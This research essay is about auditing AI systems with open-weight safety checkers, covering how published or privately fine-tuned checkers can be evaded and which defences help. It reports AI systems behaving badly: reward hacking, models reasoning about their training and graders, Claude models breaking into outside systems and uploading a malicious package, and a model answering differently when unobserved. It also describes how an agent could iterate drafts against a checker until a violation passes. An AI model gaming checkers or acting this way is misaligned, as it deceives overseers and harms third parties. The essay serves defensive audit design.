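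The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It also reports that developers can slow over-optimization by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, though each round helps less than the last. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in unintended ways, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

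A published checker is particularly vulnerable here. A developer can retrain its own reward model every few weeks, but an auditor freezes its copy of the checker to keep verdicts comparable. Nobody can change an open-weight checker unnoticed, which makes it attractive to auditors but also gives training a fixed target.

How often this happens depends on how often developers and auditors pick the same model or close relatives of it. Keeping the policy secret gives the auditor some protection here too, but little against errors that have little to do with the policy's wording, such as a bias toward replies that sound cautious and professional. The simplest precaution is to use a different model from those that scored or filtered the developer's training data. The auditor can ask the developer which models those were, and an honest developer has no reason to withhold the answer.

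Even the developer may find it hard to tell whether a checker's scores caused a habit, since many pressures act on a system at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If the method works for traits as subtle as a checker's blind spots, developers could look for drift during training.

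### A system that searches while it works

An audited system could exploit the weights itself by downloading the checker, or finding a copy on the machine it is using, and trying versions of its output until one passes. A plain customer-service assistant can't do this because it can't run other software. An AI agent that writes code and browses the internet could do it if it knew which checker to look for.

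Such agents probably have the skill, though this is an inference from other tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability only five months earlier. Downloading a checker and running it on a few hundred drafts is routine programming by comparison, and the agent gets immediate feedback from each draft's score.

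An agent also has less privacy than a developer, because it works on machines whose owner can record every command. Anyone who read the records would see it download a large model unrelated to its task. This protects an auditor only if the developer checks the records and is willing to tell the auditor what it finds.

There is less evidence on motive. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary tests, the model's written reasoning occasionally took its own future training into account, for instance by considering that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests did not mention training. Højmark and Newman, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well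 in training and keep those goals. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be the developer's goals.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a model benefits from working out what earns a reward. OpenAI has observed something related in its own models, whose reasoning late in capabilities training sometimes included elaborate speculation about how they were being tested and rewarded. Such speculation can be wrong. For example, a model may recognise a safety test and conclude that it rewards obedience to every instruction, when the right answer is to refuse a dangerous one. A model that thinks about graders in this way is closer to having a reason to exploit one, but a poor guess about what the auditor wants would get it flagged.

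Evidence in the other direction comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found no incident in which a model tried to conceal its actions, evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

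This is mildly reassuring, but the exercises gave the models no auditor to fool and nothing obvious to gain from hiding. The company also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When it later questioned Mythos 5, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Written reasoning is weak evidence about a model's motives, including GLM-5.3's apparent good intentions.

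The company did find recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. It also found that a monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation. So a system can mislead a checker without searching for its weaknesses, and apparently without trying to.

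None of these findings shows a system attacking its auditor's weights. GLM-5.3 reasoned about its training, OpenAI's models speculated about how they were being graded, and the Claude models attacked companies that had nothing to do with any audit. Each behavior could be part of an attack on an auditor's weights, but nobody has shown them combined.

A system would not need hostile goals to combine them, because a user's instructions could give it a reason to. Suppose a bank tells an agent to write marketing emails and to revise each one until an open-weight checker passes it. If a draft that breaks the rule has a 10% chance of passing, and each revision is an independent try, then 20 versions give an 88% chance that at least one will pass with the violation still in it. The bank would see a pass whether the agent had fixed the violation or had happened on wording that the checker misses,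 and so would an auditor who used the same checker with the same policy.

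## Does privately fine-tuning a public model hide its weaknesses?

If the auditor uses a private fine-tune of a public checker, the audited developer cannot run the exact model that will judge its system. But it can still run the public parent model and look for bad replies that the parent passes, hoping the private checker will pass them too. The evidence suggests that this often works, but much less well if the auditor trains the checker specifically to correct its parent's mistakes.

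### Why a fine-tune keeps its parent's errors

A model like gpt-oss-safeguard processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's output to compute features, such as whether a sentence names a product or sounds like a recommendation, and the last layer turns the final features into a verdict. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights and adjusts them slightly with each batch of examples. Features that already help with the new task change little, because changing them would not reduce the checker's errors on those examples.

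Errors can survive in the same way. Suppose the parent tends to pass replies that sound cautious and formal, even when they recommend a specific fund. The bank's auditor trains it on 5,000 labelled replies in which nearly all the violations are chatty. The private checker may get better at judging ordinary replies and still pass the formal violations, since almost none of the examples would correct that mistake. A developer who has found this weakness in the parent could then exploit it without knowing anything about the private training.

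A short formula shows how much of an attack carries over. Let g be the private checker's gradient at a particular reply. The developer can't compute g, but it can compute the parent's gradient, which points in a direction that differs from g by some angle θ. If the developer changes the reply by a small step of length ε directly against the parent's gradient, the private checker's score falls by about

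ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g and measures how sharply the private score can change. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose ε is 0.5, ‖g‖ is 2, and the reply scores 0.5 above the private checker's threshold. That last number is the margin, the amount by which the score has to fall for the reply to pass. A developer who had the private weights could lower the score by 1.0, twice the margin. With only the parent, the result depends on the cosine:

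| | cos θ = 0.8 | cos θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the private score | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Position after the step | 0.3 below the threshold | 0.4 above the threshold |
| Verdict | Pass | Flag |
| Step length needed to pass | 0.31 | 2.5 |

The attack succeeds whenever the cosine is above 0.5. At 0.1, the developer would need a step eight times as long as at 0.8. A step that long would be more likely to spoil the reply, and the formula is unreliable at that distance because it is a linear approximation around the original reply.

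For comparison, the gradients of two unrelated models are usually almost at right angles. With 1,000 features, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, because the contributions from individual features mostly cancel out, as they did when the linear checker's features were changed at random. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means that the private checker is still very similar to the public model it was fine-tuned from.

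*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested the cosine on classifiers of handwritten digits. When two classifiers had a higher cosine, the altered images that fooled one were more like those that fooled the other. The cosine is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack. But the paper calls it only a relative measure, since transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient.

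A longer private gradient can cancel out the apparent benefit of a lower cosine between the two gradients. Suppose the parent's gradient has length 1.6, and fine-tuning adds a new sensitivity of length 1.2 at right angles to it. The private gradient then has length √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2, and the cosine is 1.6/2 = 0.8. A step of 0.5 against the parent's gradient lowers both the parent's score and the private checker's score by 0.8. If the new sensitivity had length 16 instead, the cosine would fall to about 0.1, but the private score would still drop by 0.8. New knowledge helps only if it pushes bad replies further above the threshold. Otherwise, the auditor has to reduce the private checker's response in the parent's direction, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to do that.

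The formula is only a rough guide for text, which can't be changed in small steps. A developer that rewords replies and keeps those the parent passes doesn't use a gradient. Its success depends instead on how often the two checkers make the same mistakes, which shared features would also cause.

### Evidence from images and brain signals

In the largest test of inheritance, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public models, called backbones. They retrained every weight in some classifiers and trained only new layers at the end of others. They attacked each classifier with images made on other classifiers from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings, and also with images made on the backbone alone. Attacks using only the backbone were nearly as successful as attacks using the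 classifier's private weights, whichever way the classifier had been trained.

They also report that the backbone attack beat a strong attack that used only queries. However, they allowed the query attack just 10 queries per image, and they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. So the result doesn't show that a parent's weights help an attacker more than a large number of queries would. Their success rates also count images that a classifier would have got wrong without any attack, which inflates the rates but matters less when comparing two attacks on the same classifier.

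One kind of attack, which uses images made on another classifier from the same backbone, worked much less well when the target's owner had retrained every weight. It also worked less well on specialised tasks, such as recognising flower species or pet breeds, than on general ones. Spotting investment advice is also a specialised task, so this might favour the auditor, but two image datasets are weak evidence for that.

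*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) gives clearer evidence of how much full retraining helps. It studied models that interpret EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The models had to recognise which movement a person was imagining, what emotion they felt, or whether they were having a seizure. The attacker had the public parent and 20 labelled examples per category, but could not query the private model. An audited developer facing a private fine-tune would be in a similar position, though probably with far more examples.

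The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories. The table gives averages for three general-purpose parent models. The attacker could change the signal more in each column from left to right.

| Balanced accuracy | No attack | Smallest change | Medium change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer retrained | 57.3% | 34.7% | 25.5% | 21.6% |
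| All weights retrained | 63.5% | 54.9% | 49.5% | 42.7% |

Even the smallest change left the models with a retrained last layer no better than guessing, which would score about 36% on this mix of tasks. Those models lost 22.6 points, while the fully retrained models lost 8.6. Full fine-tuning therefore prevented about three fifths of the damage at the smallest change, but only about two fifths at the largest. Random noise of the same size did little harm to either kind of model, so the damage came from using knowledge of the parent model.

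Full fine-tuning therefore gives partial protection. It also made the models more accurate to begin with, so an auditor who has the resources for it has little reason to retrain only the last layer. But results varied widely around the averages. At the medium change, one fully retrained model for detecting seizures fell only from 81.8% to 77.4%, while one for imagined movement fell from 49.8% to 4.6%.

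The worst results came from a fourth parent, built specifically for imagined movement. Models fine-tuned from it lost between 44 and 60 points, and retraining every weight didn't help. Cong and colleagues suggest that a specialised parent passes on more of the features that matter for the task. If that is right, a purpose-built checker like gpt-oss-safeguard could be a riskier parent than a general-purpose model, because it already does the job the auditor wants done. The evidence comes from only one specialised parent and one task, so it justifies running the same comparison on checkers but not yet avoiding purpose-built parents.

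Under the rule from earlier, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of passing exceeds L/(G + L), so partial protection deters a developer only if it keeps the chance at or below that threshold. At the medium change, the EEG attack overturned about 60% of the correct answers of models with a retrained last layer, and 28% of those of fully retrained models. Suppose a text checker inherited errors at the same rates. If the developer would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by passing, the threshold would be 50%, so only the fully retrained checker would deter it. Either checker would deter it if the loss were four times the gain, and neither would if the loss were a quarter of the gain.

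### Why studies of language models seem to disagree

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks developed on a language model's parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, work better against it than attacks developed on unrelated models. They cite earlier work with a similar result for text classification.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Using 13 open models, the researchers tested whether nonsense strings that made one chatbot answer harmful requests also worked on others. The strings transferred poorly and inconsistently. They failed to transfer in either direction even between the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

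Both findings can be true because neither of these two Llama models is a further-trained version of the other. They share a developer, a design and a name, but their internal features need not match. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts with all of its parent's weights. Knowing that a checker was fine-tuned from a particular public model therefore reveals more about its errors than knowing only that the two belong to the same family.

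The two studies also answer different questions. An attack can transfer better from a parent model than from an unrelated one and still fail most of the time. Many of the attacks that Meade and colleagues tried barely worked even on the model they were made on. On the larger Llama model, three such attacks raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, which left little to transfer. The researchers say they aren't ruling out transferable attacks, only claiming that the methods they tried don't find them reliably.

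Some of the models had learned to refuse harmful requests only through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers. Others had also learned from people's preferences between answers. Less reassuringly for an auditor, the researchers also found that the supervised-only models refused ordinary harmful requests quite well, but most succumbed to attacks much sooner than the others. Partway through the search for effective attacks, the rate of harmful replies had risen by at least 40 points on the supervised-only models and not at all on two of the others. The researchers also trained a small model both ways and found it equally vulnerable each time, so a model's size or training data may matter more than the training method.

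An auditor would normally use supervised fine-tuning to train a checker on labelled replies. If checkers behave like these chatbots, the fine-tuned checker could score well on an ordinary test set and still be easy to fool. The comparison is loose, because refusing a request is a different task from flagging a reply.

### Training the private model against its parent

If ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the parent's weaknesses, the auditor can try to do so deliberately. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) did this for speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public model such as OpenAI's Whisper and keep the result private. They fine-tuned each of four public models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then added faint noise, with about 1/500 of the speech's energy, to recordings, choosing it to cause as many mistakes as possible in the public parent.

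The standard measure is the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words spoken. It can exceed 100 if a model adds enough extra words.

| Errors per 100 words | Clean recordings | Noise made on the public parent |
|---|---|---|
| Public parent | 24.5 | 136.0 |
| Ordinary private fine-tune | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Fine-tune with standard adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tune with TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

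The noise added about 112 errors per 100 words to the public parent models' transcripts and 76 to the private models' transcripts, roughly two thirds as many. More private data gave little extra protection. When the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on recordings from the Polish parliament, increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours kept improving accuracy on clean speech but cut errors under attack by only 4 or 5 per 100 words, to about 82.

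Standard adversarial training makes its examples against the model being trained, with the aim of reducing ε‖g‖, the largest effect that a step of length ε in any direction can have. TransferBreaker makes many of its examples against the fixed public parent instead. Training on these mainly reduces ε‖g‖cos θ, the effect of a step in the one direction that an attacker with the parent can work out. The researchers argue that this narrower goal interferes less with the model's main task. Consistent with that argument, TransferBreaker made fewer errors than standard adversarial training, both on clean recordings and under attack.

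The method has two other parts. A penalty keeps the private model's internal features for a noisy recording close to the parent's features for the clean version. A second set of examples, made using the parent's and the private model's gradients together, is meant to stop a better-informed attacker.

An attacker who knows that the defender used TransferBreaker can apply it to the same parent model with different data, then make noise on the resulting copy. On three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, this raised TransferBreaker's errors to 43.1 per 100 words, from about 24 when the noise was made on the parent. Standard adversarial training did only slightly worse against this kind of attacker, at 45.0.

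Training only on examples made against the parent did slightly better than the full method against noise made on the parent, with about 23 errors per 100 words, but much worse against the informed attacker, with about 57. An auditor who fixes only the public model's mistakes would therefore be well protected until the developer guessed what the auditor had done.

Keeping the private weights secret still helped. Even an attacker who copied the defender's data and settings exactly, so that only the randomness in training differed, caused 8 or 9 fewer errors per 100 words than an attacker who had the weights.

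The defence makes training slower and the model slightly less accurate. For one of the Whisper models, each pass through 30 hours of speech took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.9 for standard adversarial training. Four passes took most of a day instead of less than two hours. The model runs no slower afterwards. On clean recordings, it made 18.9 errors per 100 words, about 15% more than the 16.4 made by an ordinary fine-tune. For a checker, some of that lost accuracy would probably appear as a higher false-positive rate, giving the bank's staff more flags to review.

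It's hard to know how well these numbers would carry over to an audit. An attacker can change sound by tiny amounts, so gradients are more useful there than with text. A speech model also makes a decision at every word, and the attack succeeds if it makes any of them wrong, while a checker gives one verdict per reply. But a checker has only two possible verdicts, so any mistake on a bad reply lets it pass. For text, the ranking of the defences seems more likely to hold than the size of the gaps between them.

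### What a private fine-tune should change

The auditor should retrain all of the checker's weights if it has the resources. Collecting more ordinary examples is worthwhile for improving accuracy, but the Polish results suggest that it does little to remove inherited weaknesses. Removing those requires training data that includes bad replies the parent model passes.

The auditor can find the parent model's weaknesses as easily as the developer can, since both have the model. In the bank example, the auditor could start with replies that experts have already judged to be investment advice, reword them in many ways, and keep the versions that the parent misses. If the rewording preserves the advice, the label stays correct and the experts only need to check a sample. The auditor should also add acceptable replies in the same styles. If every cautious, formal reply in the new examples breaks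 the rule, the checker may learn to flag caution and formality, which would raise the false-positive rate.

The auditor also needs to measure whether the training worked, and an ordinary test set won't show this. Suppose the auditor sets aside 200 bad replies that the parent passes and keeps them out of training. If the private checker passes 150 of them, it has inherited 75% of those errors. Its evasion rate on the bank's normal replies could still be only 5%, because those replies seldom hit the parent's weak spots by chance. That 75% is close to e, the chance of success for a developer who prepares its replies on the parent. The auditor can compare it with L/(G + L) to judge whether the checker still deters an attempt.

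With both sets of weights, the auditor can also compute ‖g‖cos θ for a sample of replies, which takes little enough compute to repeat after every round of training. It should use the whole product, since the cosine alone can fall without making the checker any safer. Neither measure accounts for the risk that a developer makes its own fine-tune of the parent. To estimate that risk, the auditor could train a second checker in the same way on different data and count how many of the replies that fool one also fool the other.

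### Does it help to hide the parent?

The developer can't make use of the parent without knowing which model it is. The auditor could keep that secret along with the weights, and the image study suggests that doing so would help. Arakelyan and colleagues compared an attacker who had only the public backbone with one who knew every detail of the private training but worked from a different set of final weights. The backbone alone was at least as useful on average, though the test covered only one backbone. An auditor who publishes its training method but hides the parent may therefore help an attacker less than one who names the parent but hides the method.

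The benefit depends on the number of plausible parents. Suppose replies prepared on the right parent have a 90% chance of passing and replies prepared on the wrong one have a 35% chance. At L = 4G, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of passing is above 80%.

| Equally likely parents | Chance of passing after one guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 46% |

On these assumptions, even two candidates would be enough to deter the developer. With a smaller penalty, two might not be enough. The developer could also look for replies that pass every candidate, which takes longer, but there are only a few good open-weight checkers to try. An auditor who starts from a general-purpose model has more parents to choose from, so a developer would find it harder to cover them all.

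None of these studies tested whether an outsider could identify a checker's hidden parent from its behavior. A developer that sees the checker's verdicts on its own system's replies could compare them with the verdicts of each public candidate. If one candidate agrees with the checker much more often than the others do, especially on replies that both get wrong, it is probably the parent. The auditor could remove some of that evidence by training the checker to correct its parent's mistakes. Releasing fewer individual verdicts would remove more, but the developer needs to know which replies were flagged to fix them.

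Hiding the parent model also prevents the developer, or anyone else, from objecting to a poor choice. For example, if the auditor of an OpenAI system used a fine-tune of gpt-oss-safeguard, outsiders would want to know, because models can be lenient towards others of the same family. Anyone who worked on the checker could also reveal the parent's name, and the auditor would then have to train a new checker from a different model.

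## What happened when Google published a classifier that Gmail relied on?

In February 2024, Google published Magika, a model that identifies file types. Gmail was using the same model, with the same weights, to choose a malware scanner for each attachment. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind later used the public weights to make Gmail's copy misidentify files, tried six defences, and helped Gmail's engineers install the one that worked best. Their results show how well private copies of a public model resist an attacker with the resources to train many surrogates.

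### A model that chooses the scanner

Magika reads part of a file and outputs its most likely type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or Windows program, from a list of more than 100. It doesn't judge whether the file is harmful. Gmail's most thorough scanners each specialise in a few types and are too slow to run on everything. A file with the wrong label may therefore go to a scanner that can't recognise the malware in it. Gmail can't rely on the sender's label because anyone can remove or fake it, as Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues explain in *Magika* (2024).

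Magika's weights take up about one megabyte, far less than a language model's. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and is right about 99% of the time. Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that older methods would not have sent them.

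Google (2024) announced that it used Magika to route files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Attackers therefore had the weights and knew where Google relied on them. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might use the open model to find small changes to files that would mislead it, and that making it resist such attacks would take significant work.

Several of the same people then carried out the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public weights to edit 1,130 test files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of them, but those edits could break the files. When the researchers required files of seven common types to keep working, they had to change up to 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more bytes they always succeeded.

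These figures measure how often Magika chose the wrong type, not how often malware would reach an inbox, because Gmail also has other checks, some based on simple rules. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another, and it arrived. The test showed that the attack was possible, but not how many such files the other checks would have stopped.

### Defences that more surrogates could defeat

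The obvious response was for Gmail to stop using the public weights. Nasr and colleagues assumed that Gmail would keep its new weights secret and that an attacker would know everything else, including the model's design and how Google had trained it. This attacker can collect similar files, train surrogate models, and look for edits that mislead the surrogates, hoping the same edits will mislead Gmail's model.

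The simplest private copy is a model retrained with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training files. It does the same job as the public model with different weights. By changing ten bytes per file, an attacker using a single surrogate model in place of the private copy succeeded on only 35% of files, compared with about 90% when using Gmail's own weights. But when the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for edits that made all of them misclassify the file, the success rate rose back towards 90%.

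Unlike a private fine-tune, a retrained copy inherits no weights from the public model. It can still share the public model's mistakes, because models with the same design and similar data tend to learn the same ones. An edit that misleads fifty surrogates probably exploits a flaw that nearly every training run produces, rather than a quirk of one surrogate, so it is likely to mislead the private copy too.

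Training the original Magika took 6 days and 21 hours on a machine with one graphics card, so training 100 surrogates would take almost two years on one such machine, or a week on 100 of them. Shorter training would probably be enough, because Magika was already very accurate after a few passes through the data. The expense might deter a lone malware writer, but not a company that trains large AI models.

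When the private model had a different design from the attacker's single surrogate, the attacker had to change more bytes to get the same result. Training many surrogates, with varying numbers and sizes of layers, restored some of the attack's effectiveness. The researchers concluded that even this could not guarantee success against a defender who also had a lot of computing power.

They also tried hiding which parts of a file the private model reads. The model still read 1,536 bytes from three places, but they shifted each place by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the positions secret. An attacker with one surrogate then succeeded far less often. An attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading from different positions, again succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also submit files to the private model and see its answers could narrow down the positions and needed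 less computation.

These three changes had little effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary files, but adversarial training reduced it. In adversarial training, the private model learned from ordinary files and from files that the researchers had edited to mislead the public model, changing up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit, and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit. If Gmail received the same mix of files as the test set, each lost percentage point would mean more than a billion extra mistakes a week.

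Adversarial training also protected only against edits no larger than those used in training. When an attacker changed more bytes, the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. TransferBreaker, the defence for speech recognition, did better with a similar approach, but its tests limited the attacker to faint noise. Nobody has to read or listen to a malware file, so an attacker has little reason to keep the changes small. The researchers did not pursue this defence further because an attacker could also use adversarial training on the surrogates.

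### Separating the public model from the private one

The owner of both models can also change the public one before releasing it. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) studied what happens when a company runs a large model on its servers and publishes a smaller version for phones. In tests on image classifiers, the phone version let an attacker fool the server's model with 10 to 100 times fewer queries.

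Their defence, similarity unpairing, trains the public model to minimise

task error + λ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients for the same input, the same angle that determines how well an attack transfers from a parent to a private fine-tune. The number λ sets how much the training cares about separating the gradients compared with getting the answers right.

Hong and colleagues tested this on models they had compressed for phones. The third column below compares the damage from an attack prepared on the public model with that from one prepared on the private weights. The last two columns are for an attacker who uses the public model and can also query the private one.

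| | Public model's accuracy | Damage compared with having the private weights | Average queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, before unpairing | 91% | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| Small images, after | 91% | 31% | 1,132 | 74% |
| Large images, before unpairing | 76% | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Large images, after | 73% | 91% | 240 | 97% |

The defence worked much better on the small images, which fell into 10 categories, than on the large ones, which fell into 1,000. On the harder task, it forced the attacker to make many more queries but seldom stopped the attack from succeeding. The researchers thought longer training might improve the results on large images.

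Too large a λ can reduce both accuracy and protection. On an uncompressed model for small images, a λ of 1 cut the relative damage from 100% to 9% and lowered accuracy by about one point. With a λ of 10, accuracy fell to 72% and the damage rose back to 86%. The formula also rewards negative cosines, although the safest value is 0. At −1, reversing the public gradient would reveal the private one exactly.

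For Magika, unpairing reduced the success of an attacker who had only the public model, and it barely affected that model's accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the defence could train surrogates with the same formula. With more surrogates, the attacker needed to change far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate.

An auditor who starts from someone else's open-weight checker can't change the public model. The auditor could apply the penalty to the private checker instead, which would separate the gradients just as well but might make the private checker less accurate.

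Hong and colleagues also describe a defence that would work perfectly by their standard. The owner could train the public and private models separately, with different data, designs and methods. Publishing one would then give attackers nothing they couldn't have made themselves. But the owner would have to do everything twice, and the phone model would be less accurate, since small models usually do better when derived from large ones. An auditor could do the same by training a private checker that has no public parent, but would lose the head start that an open-weight model provides.

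### Scrambling each file with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles each file before the private model processes it. The general idea dates back to at least 2018, when *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* proposed giving a classifier a secret key that the attacker lacks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) used a key to transform blocks of an image.

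Nasr and colleagues took their scrambling from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encryption. AES works on 16 bytes at a time. In each round, it substitutes the bytes, rearranges them, mixes them together and combines them with material from the key. Normal encryption uses at least ten rounds. The private version of Magika uses one:

1. The system takes the usual 1,536 bytes from the file and divides them into 96 blocks of 16.
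2. It puts each block through one round of AES with the secret key.
3. The model, which has learned from files scrambled with that key, identifies the type.

The model can still learn because the same block always gives the same scrambled result, so a pattern typical of PDFs turns into a different pattern that is just as typical of PDFs. One round also leaves similar blocks fairly similar. In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block affects four of its 16 bytes, while after two rounds the change affects all 16. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added rounds, and it also fell when they used a version of AES that makes each block depend on the one before.

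The single AES round only has to make the private model respond differently from any surrogate the attacker can train. One round is poor encryption, but the attacker wrote the file, so there is no need to hide it from them. Secret reading positions didn't make the responses different enough, because surrogates covering a range of positions came close enough to the real ones. An AES key has at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a surrogate trained with the wrong key learns from different patterns.

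To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and looked for edits that misled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, only about 20% of those edits misled the private model. Some of these might have worked without the surrogates, since changing 50 bytes at random also causes mistakes. Nasr and colleagues concluded that having the public model gives an attacker no advantage against this defence. However, they tested it with only 512 surrogates, an eighth of the largest number they used against secret reading positions. More surrogates would still cover a negligible share of the possible keys, but they might reveal edits that work with almost any key.

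The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, while the model takes about five milliseconds. One round of scrambling reduces accuracy only slightly. Google could therefore continue publishing Magika while protecting Gmail with a version that no longer matches the public one. It released a new public version in November 2025, and according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), people were downloading the tool more than a million times a month.

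The defence has several limits. An attacker who obtains the private weights and the key has the same access as in the original attack. An attacker who can submit enough files to the private model and see the results can search for mistakes directly, which the researchers found works better than using surrogates. Attacks made on unrelated models might also transfer. The researchers suspect that scrambling suits Magika because file types have very different patterns, so it might reduce accuracy much more on tasks that depend on subtler patterns.

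Whether a 20% success rate is low enough depends on what the attacker stands to lose. A malware sender loses almost nothing when an email is blocked, so the defence is unlikely to deter anyone and Gmail needs its other checks. The same defence could deter a developer who faces a substantial penalty in an audit, if it worked as well for language.

### Would this work for a language checker?

Some of the Magika results probably apply to language checkers. Retraining a checker and keeping the new copy secret gives limited protection against an attacker who can train many copies, and an AI developer can do that much more easily than most malware writers. If one fine-tune of a public checker takes five hours on a graphics card, 512 would take less than two weeks on ten cards. The auditor should test a private checker against many surrogates, because testing against only one could make it look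 much safer than it is.

Scrambling is harder to apply to language checkers. Google could train Magika from scratch on scrambled files in about a week, but a language checker gets most of its ability from earlier training on enormous amounts of readable text. If the auditor scrambles the words, the checker loses much of that benefit, and fine-tuning on a few thousand scrambled replies won't restore it.

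Research on privacy gives an idea of the cost. Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer medical exam questions in which they had encrypted some or all of the words. These are the results for one medical model, Llama-3-Med42-8B, with a form of AES:

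| Words encrypted in the question | Accuracy with readable answer options | Accuracy with options encrypted in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – |
| Sensitive words only | 67.2% | 56.1% |
| Every word | 53.5% | 37.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so encrypting everything removed most of what the model could do beyond guessing. Encrypting only the sensitive words, mainly medical terms, names and numbers, did less harm. The equivalent for the bank's checker would be to scramble fund names and amounts and leave the rest of the reply readable, but a developer could then still look for weaknesses in the readable part.

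A gentler method swaps each token for another according to a secret list. In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) swapped tokens that language models treat as similar in meaning, then fine-tuned four models on the altered text. The models kept 82% to 87% of their normal average score on seven tests. With random swaps, which are closer to what AES does, they kept 48% to 73%. The swaps that preserve the most ability are the ones that least change how the model represents the text, and they may also leave more of its weaknesses in place. As with Gmail's key, the protection ends if the secret list leaks.

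Scrambling may affect larger models less. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with its words in a fixed but unnatural order and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The reordering raised perplexity by 58% for the small GPT-2 and by 17% for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. However, the increase was about 22% for all four smaller Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so size alone doesn't reliably reduce it.

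Text can be disguised with little loss of accuracy, but the disguise may not be secret. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a small network to alter the numbers that represent each token before a 27-billion-weight model reads them. The model's accuracy on exam questions fell only from 82.3% to 80.7%, although stronger disguises turned about twice as many correct answers wrong. But an attacker who could run any copy of the network trained by the same method recovered every word of the test prompts. The network had no key, so keeping one copy private did not prevent the attack.

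All four studies measured how much scrambling harms a language model's performance, and none tested whether it makes a checker harder to evade. There is reason to expect less protection than Gmail got. To judge scrambled replies, the bank's checker has to learn to recover their meaning and tone. If it learns from the same labelled examples as before, it will probably learn the same leniency towards cautious, formal replies, and a developer could find that weakness with an ordinary unscrambled surrogate. Scrambling should work better against the gibberish that gradient searches tend to produce, because the gibberish depends on particular tokens for its effect, but an auditor can already spot such text by eye.

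## Do several checkers together close the gap?

An auditor can run several checkers on every reply, since one may catch what another misses. The gain depends on how often the checkers miss the same replies, and language models share many of their mistakes. A developer who has the weights of every checker can also search for replies that get past all of them. Using several checkers therefore helps most if some are secret and make different mistakes from the public ones.

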